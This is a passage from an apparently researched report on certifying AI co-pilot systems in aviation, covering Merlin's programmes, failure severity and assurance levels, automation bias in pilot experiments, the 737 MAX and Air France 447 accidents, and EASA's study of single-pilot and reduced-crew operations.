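Merlin's military work has also moved slowly. The company has a contract worth up to $105 million with US Special Operations Command to put the system on the C-130J, a four-engined transport. Trank's slides scheduled demonstration flights for the third quarter of 2025, but the programme did not pass its critical design review until June 2026. In November, *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* (Ryan, 2026) described an order that was still moving the programme towards ground tests and flight demonstrations. On the KC-135 tanker, Merlin had completed some early test flights by October 2025, according to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Toward Certification With New Zealand's CAA*.

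A military flight would prove less to a civil regulator than it might seem to. Trank explains that the Air Force can accept a design that fails a requirement if it decides the mission justifies the risk, and can tailor the approval to that mission. Civil regulators have much less freedom to do this because they protect passengers and people on the ground who never agreed to the risk.

### The same misread clearance in three designs

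In the earlier example, a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet, but the AI hears 3,000, and another aircraft is crossing at 4,000. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends tracing each failure like this back to its causes and forward through every later decision, including the human's choice between the AI's advice and their own judgement. The outcome here depends heavily on what the AI is allowed to do with the wrong altitude.

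Suppose first that the digital co-pilot only makes a suggestion. The screen shows 3,000 feet, but the pilot heard the controller say 5,000, reads 5,000 back and sets it on the autopilot. The mistake causes a moment of confusion, and engineers might class the failure as minor.

If the AI prepares the descent and waits for approval, a pilot who remembers 5,000 will refuse, but a busy pilot may agree without thinking. The controller may catch the mistake when the AI reads back the wrong altitude, but controllers miss some incorrect readbacks too. Major would be a reasonable class because the safety margin now depends on the pilot paying attention at the moment of approval.

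If the AI acts immediately, it selects 3,000 feet and starts to descend. From 9,000 feet, at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft takes two minutes and 40 seconds to reach 5,000 feet and another 40 seconds to reach the other aircraft's altitude. The pilot has time to step in, but nothing prompts the pilot to check. The controller's radar and the collision-avoidance system may still prevent a collision, so engineers could argue for classifying the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic. That argument is much harder to make with no pilot on board.

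These classes are judgements, and a real aircraft's assessment could be stricter. The table shows what they would mean for the speech recogniser if it handled ten altitude clearances per flight hour. The last column uses the same 95% confidence calculation as for failure-free flight hours.

| What the AI does with the altitude | Plausible class and assurance level | Highest allowed error rate | Error-free clearances needed to show it |
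|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests it | Minor, Level D | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Waits for the pilot's approval | Major, Level C | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Acts, with a pilot watching | Hazardous, Level B | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Acts, with nobody on board | Catastrophic, Level A | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

The FAA does not ask for a calculation in the minor class, so the first row is only a guide. Developers could test on recorded radio calls far more cheaply than in flight. Three million recordings with verified answers would be a big project, but perhaps feasible if they came from enough different controllers, accents and radios. Three hundred million seems out of reach. For comparison, the MLEAP project's target for its transcriber of controllers' speech was 10% of words wrong. Most wrong words do not change an altitude, and a system can reject an altitude that makes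 no sense, but the gap is still very wide.

The assurance levels are the strongest reason for keeping a pilot in the design, stronger even than the numbers, and they come from the certification system rather than from company claims. EASA and the draft industry standard stop at Level C for trained models, so a developer can apply now if its system only makes suggestions or waits for approval. If the system acts on its own interpretation, the developer would have to find another safeguard first or wait for the rules to change.

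It depends on the pilot knowing the right altitude from a source other than the AI. A pilot who has handed over the radio may stop listening closely, and pilots are often poor at catching the mistakes of automation they supervise. If the pilot's only source is the system's own proposal, approving it repeats the error. The failure would then belong in the hazardous row, whatever the pilot says aloud. An applicant would probably have to show regulators that pilots still hear and remember the clearance, or give pilots another way to check it, such as replaying the controller's words.

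Approval also takes up the pilot's attention. Saying "Authorize" ten times an hour is not much work, but a pilot who checks each proposal carefully saves less effort than one who lets the system act without approval. Developers will therefore be tempted to drop the approval step for routine instructions, which would move those instructions down a row in the table.

### Other reasons for the co-pilot role

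#### Fitting it to existing aircraft

Merlin plans to install its system in existing aircraft, including the Caravan, the King Air and the Twin Otter, according to AIN (2025). Keeping a pilot makes this easier because the cockpit and its controls can stay, and the pilot can do whatever the system does not, such as looking at a smoking engine or resetting a circuit breaker. A pilotless conversion would have to automate those jobs or find a way to do without them.

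The companies also claim that each new aircraft type will be cheaper to certify than the one before. Merlin's chief executive, Matt George, told investors in Merlin Labs' *Q1 2026 Earnings* (2026) that agreed methods and reusable documents should help with later aircraft. In August 2026 New Zealand let the company's own engineers approve certain design changes, which AVweb's *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* describes as a way to reduce cost. But Merlin has not finished certifying its first aircraft, so its cost can't yet be compared with that of a second. AIN notes that Merlin has also not explained how tests on a small Part 23 aeroplane would count towards certifying a large Part 25 one.

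To fit its software to an aircraft, Merlin needs technical data, and sometimes source code, that only the aircraft's manufacturer holds. The company warns in its filings with the US financial regulator that a manufacturer could refuse to provide them if it sees Merlin as a competitor.

#### Data from supervised flights

A co-pilot system can enter service early and gather data while a human prevents its mistakes from doing harm. Merlin has flown cargo in New Zealand partly to collect such data. The company calls thousands of hours of certified flight data an asset that rivals cannot buy or copy.

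The safety value of those hours depends on what the developer records. If the software logs every proposal and the pilot's response, the developer can count and study each rejected proposal as an error that harmed nobody. But when a pilot approves a wrong altitude, the software logs a success. Somebody would have to compare a sample of the logs with the radio recordings to find out how often that happens.

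Thousands of hours also fall far short of the 300,000 hours without a failure needed to show that a system meets even the target for major failures. Merlin also tells investors that the data from each flight will make its core software more capable. But hours flown with an old version do not automatically count towards a new one, so it will be difficult for the company to use its data to improve the system while building up a long record for one version.

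#### Liability

It is harder to establish whether liability plays a part, because there is little public evidence that it drives developers' designs. In the United States the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and a digital co-pilot doesn't change that rule. If a pilot approves a wrong altitude and an accident follows, the developer can point to the approval. This may offer less protection than developers hope. Under the FAA's roadmap, the people who design the system remain accountable, and a court might well ask why they relied on a pilot to catch an error that the system had made sound plausible.

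#### Acceptance by pilots

The evidence is thin but fairly consistent. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language-model guidance system with novice and expert pilots. Participants and outside experts wanted an assistant that defers to the pilot, and one participant worried about relying on it too much under pressure. The Air Line Pilots Association likewise accepts automation that supports pilots but not automation that replaces them.

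These views support advisers more clearly than they support Merlin's design. A pilot who welcomes help with a checklist may feel differently about sitting idle while software talks to the controller. Pilots may also trust a system less, however well it works, if they think it is meant to take a colleague's job.

#### Crew rules

Airlines must fly large freighters with at least two pilots, and changing that rule would require regulators in many countries to act. A digital co-pilot that works alongside the existing crew needs no such change, which makes it easier to introduce. But because it saves no salaries, a cargo airline would need another reason to pay for it.

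### Whether the pilot is meant to stay

For the Stanford assistant and FOR-DEC AI, the adviser does seem to be the end product. Neither is connected to the flight controls, and their developers describe them as tools for crews. The Stanford team has since built a version that talks to pilots and can process images. Such changes may make the adviser more capable, but they would not give it control of the aircraft.

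Merlin describes its plans differently to different audiences. George told CNN that the company was not "flipping a switch to uncrewed airplanes" and wanted to put AI alongside human pilots and build trust. He presented Condor, the version for large aircraft, to investors as working alongside the pilots already in the cockpit, then spoke of an "eventual transition to single pilot" operations. Slides the company gave New Zealand's regulator in 2024 describe its aim as flying aircraft with "reduced crew, and eventually autonomously". These statements are compatible, since a company can start with two pilots and hope to remove both eventually, but the CNN interview alone gives an incomplete picture of the plan.

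The business case for Condor also points toward smaller crews. Merlin cites a forecast shortfall of nearly 30,000 pilots in the United States as a reason for airlines to want the system. But a system that works beside two pilots would not relieve that shortage unless it made flights so much more productive that airlines needed fewer of them. FlightGlobal reports that the military's Special Operations contract is also for demonstrating reduced-crew operations.

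Merlin Pilot's maker intends it as a step towards aircraft with fewer pilots, but how much it helps to show that such aircraft are safe is less certain. The hardware, the flight control software and the experience of working with regulators would carry over. The approval of the speech recogniser would not carry over so easily. If regulators accept it at Level C because a pilot confirms every clearance, that reason no longer holds once the pilot is removed, and the developer has to show an error rate ten thousand times lower for the same function.

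## How well a pilot can catch the AI's mistakes

A developer can argue for Level C only if the pilot will notice the AI's errors and correct them in time. Researchers have tested whether pilots do this since well before language models existed. The experiments are small, but in several of them most pilots missed the error.

### What the pilot's check is worth

Suppose that the AI makes a dangerous error once in 10³ flight hours. If the pilot misses one error in 10, the remaining rate is

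10⁻³ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.

Even if a very attentive pilot misses only one in 100 of this AI's mistakes, the rate of uncaught mistakes is 10⁻⁵, which only just meets the target for major failures.

For the misheard altitude, requiring the pilot's approval lowered the severity class, which relaxed the target from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. By the same arithmetic, this is justified only if pilots approve no more than one wrong altitude in 100. Testers could show that at 95% confidence if pilots caught every one of about 300 simulated errors. Pilots watch more closely once an error has surprised them, so each pilot should probably be tested on only one error, which means recruiting about 300 pilots. The experiments described below had between 8 and 32 pilots.

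A pilot can also easily miss one error in 10. The pilot has to notice the error, work out what is wrong and take the right action in time. A pilot who succeeds 97% of the time at each step still misses about 9% of errors.

The multiplication also assumes that pilots' lapses are unrelated to the AI's errors, but a noisy radio call can mislead both the pilot and the AI. If a tenth of the AI's errors occur in conditions where the pilot misses half of them, and the pilot misses 1% of the rest, the pilot misses 5.9% of the errors overall.

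### How pilots come to miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. People then act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though they had been reminded beforehand that they could check five other indicators.

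Advice can also be plausible but incomplete. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang and colleagues asked 32 professional pilots from four German airlines to choose diversion airports in a simulated Airbus A320. In the last of three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the software recommended Hanover. It did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would divert there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information shown in its table of airports. Even so, six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of the eight who saw the table without AI support.

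With only eight pilots in the group, the true share could be from about 40% to 93%. The researchers also told pilots who asked that the airline would accept Hanover, which made Hanover more tempting. But the pilots were under no time pressure, and even 40% is four times the 10% miss rate assumed above.

*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect with eight helicopter pilots. One display suggested a single route around bad weather. In situations the displays were not designed to handle, pilots using it found the best solution in 6 of 16 cases. They found it in 14 of 16 cases with a plain map, and in the same number with a display that showed the limits on possible routes and left the choice to them. They still preferred the display that suggested a route, so pilots' approval of an assistant is weak evidence that it is safe.

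Researchers designed these situations to expose mistakes, so the results do not show how often pilots miss errors on ordinary flights.

Pilots also miss errors when they lose situational awareness, their current picture of what the aircraft is doing and what may happen next. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots flying with modern cockpit displays were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a current picture helps. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots who had used the display to follow nearby airports during cruise before seeing a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who saw only the recommendation. Many had already chosen an airport for such an emergency and needed only to confirm it. The statistical evidence for the difference is weak.

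Mode confusion occurs when the pilot believes the automation is doing one job while it is doing another. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* lists Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983, as a case of flawed mode indication. Its autopilot was probably holding a compass heading while the crew believed it was following the programmed route. A digital co-pilot can add new modes. The display that Zhang and colleagues built might highlight a 16-knot crosswind after an engine failure but not in normal flight, so a pilot who forgot to change the mode could mistake an unsuitable airport for a good one.

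Pilots can also lose manual skill, and with it the ability to recover after noticing an error. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a finding that students who practised with generative AI scored 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. The students were learning a skill for the first time, so the figure may not apply to experienced pilots.

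### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

A pilot who flies 800 hours a year with an AI that errs once in 1,000 hours will encounter an error about every 15 months. If the developer makes the AI a hundred times more reliable, most pilots will never encounter one in their careers. They will have little reason to keep checking and no practice at catching errors. The table shows the possible effect, using invented rates at which pilots miss errors.

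| AI errors | How often one pilot meets an error | Assumed share missed | Remaining errors per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | Every 15 months | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | Every 12.5 years | 1 in 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | Every 125 years | 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the second row, the AI makes a tenth as many errors, but twice as many get past the pilot. This can happen only if the pilot was good at catching errors to begin with. If the pilot had already been missing one in 10, then missing every error the improved AI makes would only keep the total the same.

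*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues with automated aids that were very reliable but not perfect. People using the aids performed worse than people without them, missing 55% of the events that the automation failed to report and following its wrong instructions nearly every time. The experiments show that a good aid can make people worse at checking, but they don't show how the miss rate changes as errors become rarer. Testing this realistically with errors that occur once in 10,000 hours would take far too long.

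Some evidence suggests that trained people are less prone to automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a rate of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among West Point cadets, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did their usual kind of work. But the pilots who chose Hanover were also experts doing a familiar task, as were the radiologists in a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong.

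### The assumed pilot response on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS operated in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

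Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, lists the assumptions about pilots behind this decision:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with ordinary control movements.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
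- They would follow the procedures they had memorised, which for a runaway stabiliser include switching off its electric motor.

FAA guidance allowed Boeing to make these assumptions. Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, not a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not see the other warnings that such a fault would cause.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS then began to push the nose down. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it does not operate with the flaps extended. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew do not seem to have connected the flaps with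 the nose-down movements, which would make this a case of mode confusion. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

Another 157 people died on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Its crew apparently did switch off the stabiliser motor, but the recorded data suggest it was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

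A different Lion Air crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. So the response Boeing assumed was possible, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded that way.

If failing to recover is catastrophic, the earlier arithmetic justifies the major class only when crews fail to recover less than once in 10,000 times. A catastrophic classification would also have triggered the rule against single failures, which would have been hard to meet for a function that depended on one sensor.

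The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess designs that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly, accounting for every alert pilots might face at once. It asked the FAA to notify other regulators, develop ways to validate assumptions about pilots, and put those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned diagnostic displays that help pilots identify the most urgent action. The NTSB also noted that a joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make mistakes with a particular design.

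Manufacturers may still count on pilots, but they need realistic evidence that pilots will respond correctly. MCAS was conventional software, but the developer of a digital co-pilot could also wrongly assume that pilots will respond correctly. Catching a misheard altitude in a quiet simulator is weak evidence that pilots would catch it during an engine problem, with a warning sounding and a controller talking.

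### Air France 447 and sudden handover

Automation can also cause trouble when it stops. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand without reliable speed readings. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

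The NTSB compares the crew's difficulties with those on the two 737 MAX flights. It cites the French investigators' conclusion that the failure messages, which appeared one after another, did not help the crew quickly diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure. The investigators recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for such situations, and later rated EASA's response only partially adequate.

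A digital co-pilot would probably hand over control at similarly bad moments. If its developers program it to disconnect outside its operational design domain, it will disconnect when the weather, the sensors or the aircraft are already unusual. The pilot may not have flown by hand for hours and will have to work out what is happening while controlling the aircraft.

### Wrong advice from language models

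*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator experiment, based on real accidents, with 23 pilots. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to aircraft manuals and other flying material. The other group used LISA, the researchers' own assistant, which compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

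In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off, and the only safe choice was to stay on the ground. All 11 pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the aircraft was heavy and the air was hot and thin. The handbook called for take-off with the flaps up, but many training aircraft perform better with them slightly down.

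Nine of the 11 pilots did not use the language model in the second scenario. The other two asked about the flaps, received wrong advice and crashed. Arnold and colleagues explain that the answer confirmed a mistake most of the pilots were already inclined to make. A pilot adds hardly any protection when the AI and the pilot are wrong in the same way.

The crashes are a warning, but they do not give a reliable estimate of the danger. In the second scenario, both pilots who used the model crashed, but so did five of the nine who ignored it. If the model's advice had made no difference, there would still have been about a 38% chance that both users were among the seven pilots who crashed. The experiment also had no group without an assistant. LISA's good results may be partly due to the scenarios, since its developers built it from accident reports and tested it on recreated accidents. Newer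 language models may make fewer such mistakes, but that alone would not make pilots better at catching the remaining ones.

Larger effects have appeared outside aviation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a language model chosen because it was usually wrong on the questions asked. Accuracy was 9% among people who could consult the model and 27% among people without AI. Paying for correct answers raised accuracy with the model only to 16%. The participants presumably had less relevant training than pilots with a cockpit checklist, so these numbers do not apply directly to flying.

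JARVIS, an EU-funded project, may provide results from a larger group of professional pilots. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that 21 commercial pilots flew three simulated situations with and without an assistant in September and October 2025. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, workload and awareness, but were still evaluating the data at the time of the report. Results from the Stanford and Air Force trial are not yet available either.

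### What might help pilots catch more errors

A display could show how uncertain the AI is, but this helps only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. The software that recommended Hanover had no information about traffic that could have lowered its certainty. None of the pilot experiments described here tested a numerical confidence display. The nearest evidence is from *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026), which compared two versions of an assistant that differed in transparency. More transparency did not necessarily increase pilots' trust, but it helped them judge whether their trust was appropriate. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task.

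Another option is to give pilots hints instead of recommendations. In the Hanover scenario, four of eight pilots who saw only hints, in the form of highlighted information, chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did three of eight who saw both hints and recommendations. The team's later summary, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), describes continuous hints as leading to less over-reliance than recommendations. The result is encouraging, but if hints and recommendations worked equally well, a gap as large as four against six out of eight would still appear about 30% of the time.

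A pilot can approve the AI's proposal without checking it, so it would be better for the pilot to decide first. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance among people working with AI, though the evidence it cites is not specific to pilots. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the two pilots in the recommendations group who did think of the traffic had both ignored the software's advice at first. Several pilots suggested hiding the recommendation until they had made their own decision, and one compared this to a captain asking for the first officer's view before giving an opinion. For an altitude clearance, the pilot could enter the altitude first, and the software could then compare it with the altitude the speech recogniser transcribed. An error by either the pilot or the recogniser would produce a mismatch, unless both made the same error.

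To address mode confusion, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a display that shows which tasks belong to the pilot and which to the assistant. Initial results suggest that it can support work in the cockpit, but this finding is not specific to catching errors.

Training needs to do more than explain the AI's limits, because the pilots in the Hanover scenario already knew that the software considered only the information in its table. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) recommends suitable training and gradual introduction of new functions, based on a four-year project, but does not report whether trained pilots catch more wrong advice. Airlines could include wrong advice in routine simulator sessions without warning the pilots, both to give them practice and to measure how often they miss it.

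Making pilots feel responsible may also help, but telling them they are accountable may not. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this does not show that an airline could create that attitude through training.

The assistant could also monitor the pilot. *AdaptiveCoPilot* adjusted its guidance to the pilot's measured workload. Researchers tested it with eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit, comparing it with random guidance and with no virtual guidance. The study measured how well pilots performed their tasks, so it does not establish whether monitoring would help them notice bad advice. Eye tracking might show that a pilot had not looked at the altitude before approving it, but a pilot can look at a number without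 checking it.

EASA wrote in September 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the human to have a clear and workable role, supported by training, alerts, a way to override the AI and a way to recover. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA's paper describes what an applicant should address but sets no limit on how many errors a pilot may miss. A developer could use simulator trials to test whether the role is realistic, with the AI giving wrong advice while the crew is busy with another failure.

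## Flying with fewer pilots or none

Pilots do more than catch the AI's mistakes, and with fewer pilots, someone or something else has to do their other jobs. Manufacturers have proposed reducing the crew in steps. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one may sleep during cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way. A pilotless aircraft has no pilot on board, but staff on the ground usually supervise it.

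European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. EASA commissioned a large study of whether airlines could fly as safely with fewer.

### The jobs a pilot leaves behind

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists what a single pilot of a large aeroplane would have to manage: the flight path, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, the engines and systems, and command decisions. Having two pilots also lets each check the other's work and take over if the other collapses.

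| Job | With one pilot left | With nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | Software checks the predictable tasks, and the pilot self-checks the rest | An independent monitor checks the flying system |
| Incapacitation | The aircraft detects it, stays safe and lands | Remote staff can still fall ill or asleep |
| Unforeseen failures | The pilot diagnoses and flies at the same time | Software responds, perhaps with remote help |
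| Seeing other traffic | One pair of eyes and a collision-avoidance system | Sensors must find all traffic |
| Talking to controllers | No second listener | A remote operator or a speech model |
| Judgement outside the procedures | One person decides alone | A remote operator decides, if the link works |

Some of these jobs are harder to hand over than they look. A collision-avoidance system relies on the other aircraft's transponder, so it cannot detect a glider without one. Pilots in EASA's study described someone reading back a heading correctly over the radio, then setting a different one on the autopilot. The controller hears nothing wrong, and only a second person looking at the panel is likely to notice the error.

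### How EASA's study worked

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, with the German Aerospace Center among its partners. The researchers first described how two pilots handle situations ranging from a routine radio call to a fuel leak. They then went through the same situations with one pilot asleep and looked for what was missing. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

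Pilots already fly alone for short periods. EASA's guidance on "controlled rest" allows one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and that pilot then needs 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The proposed solo segments would last 120 to 150 minutes. Rutten and colleagues therefore found several situations similar to those that airlines accept today, except that the other pilot would be absent for longer and lose track of more of the flight.

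The study can identify what systems supporting a lone pilot must do. It cannot rule out that a future cockpit will meet those requirements, because the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they were developing.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested how first officers cope alone. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires and gradually got worse. In the other, the aircraft lost one hydraulic system and then another.

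The captain left the cockpit before the trouble began. When the first officer called for help, the captain returned in about two minutes but was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty. Half of these crews later chose a different airport. One first officer chose an airport that was closed and discovered the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a warning came on.

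Waiting for the captain could also be a poor choice. After the double hydraulic failure, the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible, but one first officer kept flying towards Iceland, away from airports in the British Isles, until the captain could help.

A second pilot did not solve every problem either. Three crews left the thrust reversers out of their landing calculation, which made all the nearby runways look too short, so they flew about an hour further to London. Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether the omission was deliberate.

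Captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, often by helping with performance calculations instead of only watching. Several pilots called the rule artificial. This result suggests that crews would not follow such a rule in an emergency, even if an airline wrote it into its manual.

During the hydraulic failures, three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another rated it near zero. The autopilot kept working throughout, and pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older or less automated Airbus.

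The trial shows ways a lone pilot can go wrong, but not how often. With four changed decisions out of eight, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. No crew flew the scenarios with both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so the trial can't show how many of these mistakes an ordinary crew would have made. The captains had also been awake the whole time, which probably made the handover easier than it would be at night over the Atlantic.

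### Waking up to an engine fire

The other experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), used real sleep in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig. The researchers wanted ten crews but could recruit only five. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. Each captain then flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit.

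Two crews completed the planned segment, and their first officers slept for an average of 99 minutes. For the other three crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later.

Both groups pressed the fire button after about a minute and released the second extinguisher after about two. The woken crews took 6.1 minutes on average to clear the fire warning, while the others took 2.3. Much of the difference came from one crew that took 11 minutes, and the researchers did not consider clearing the warning urgent. In one of the woken crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs.

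With one unfit pilot out of three, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The published research that Rutten and colleagues reviewed is more informative. It shows that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes and that people are poor at judging when their own has worn off.

The pilots left to fly alone may be a greater concern. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They were not allowed coffee or food during the experiment, which may have made them more tired than they would normally be. But if the pilot flying falls asleep during the other's rest period, nobody is monitoring the aircraft.

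Some emergencies leave a sleeping pilot no time to wake up properly. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what is happening and put on a mask in that time. The aircraft could begin the emergency descent by itself, but both pilots might be unconscious by then.

### When the only pilot collapses

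A second pilot is a very effective backup for an incapacitated one. Rutten and colleagues cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. With only 51 airline cases, we can be 95% confident that the second pilot fails less than about 6% of the time, but we can't rule out a failure rate just below that.

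Aviation doctors use a "1% rule", which accepts a pilot whose risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, this is about 10⁻⁶ per hour. The usual reasoning assumes that a tenth of flight time is critical, mainly near the ground, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one critical case in 100. The resulting accident rate is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

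which is the target for catastrophic failures. With one pilot and no backup, any incapacitation could end in a crash, so the rate is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. An automatic system that takes over and lands would have to fail no more than once in 1,000 incapacitations to restore the original figure.

The starting rate is uncertain. The study's final report gives a probability on the order of 10⁻⁶ for airline pilots aged 55 to 65, while the single-pilot report cites 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, about 20 times lower. Even at the lower rate, the automatic system must not fail in more than about one in 45 cases.

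Partial incapacitation seems to be far more common. More than 4,000 pilots answered the study's survey questions about it, and they reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include many cases of ordinary tiredness. But a tired pilot who makes strange inputs is harder for a machine to recognise than one who has slumped over the controls.

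In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds, and as long as four minutes, to recognise a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras may work badly in poor light or when pilots wear sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. Software could check for missing or illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods in cruise. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but an incapacitation would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

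A delay of a few minutes in detecting that the pilot is ill may not matter in cruise with the autopilot on. But on approach, an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute loses more than 1,000 feet in 90 seconds. A single-pilot airliner would therefore need almost instant detection near the ground, or automation that could prevent a crash without detecting the illness first.

Toilet breaks pose a milder form of the same problem. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average, which is less than a 150-minute solo segment. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to a colleague who had just woken up.

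### Why a single-pilot airliner must be able to fly itself

The single-pilot report compares several ways to replace the second pilot. Applying the rules for small aircraft would not give equivalent safety, because regulators accept lower standards for those aircraft. A trained flight attendant could act as a backup, but would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. A ground operator could work with one aircraft throughout the flight, but the airline would still pay two people for each flight. Sharing an operator among several flights would save money, but that person might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

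This leaves automation, perhaps with help from the ground. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself, since its only pilot could collapse at any moment. The pilot would mainly monitor the aircraft and make decisions in unforeseen circumstances.

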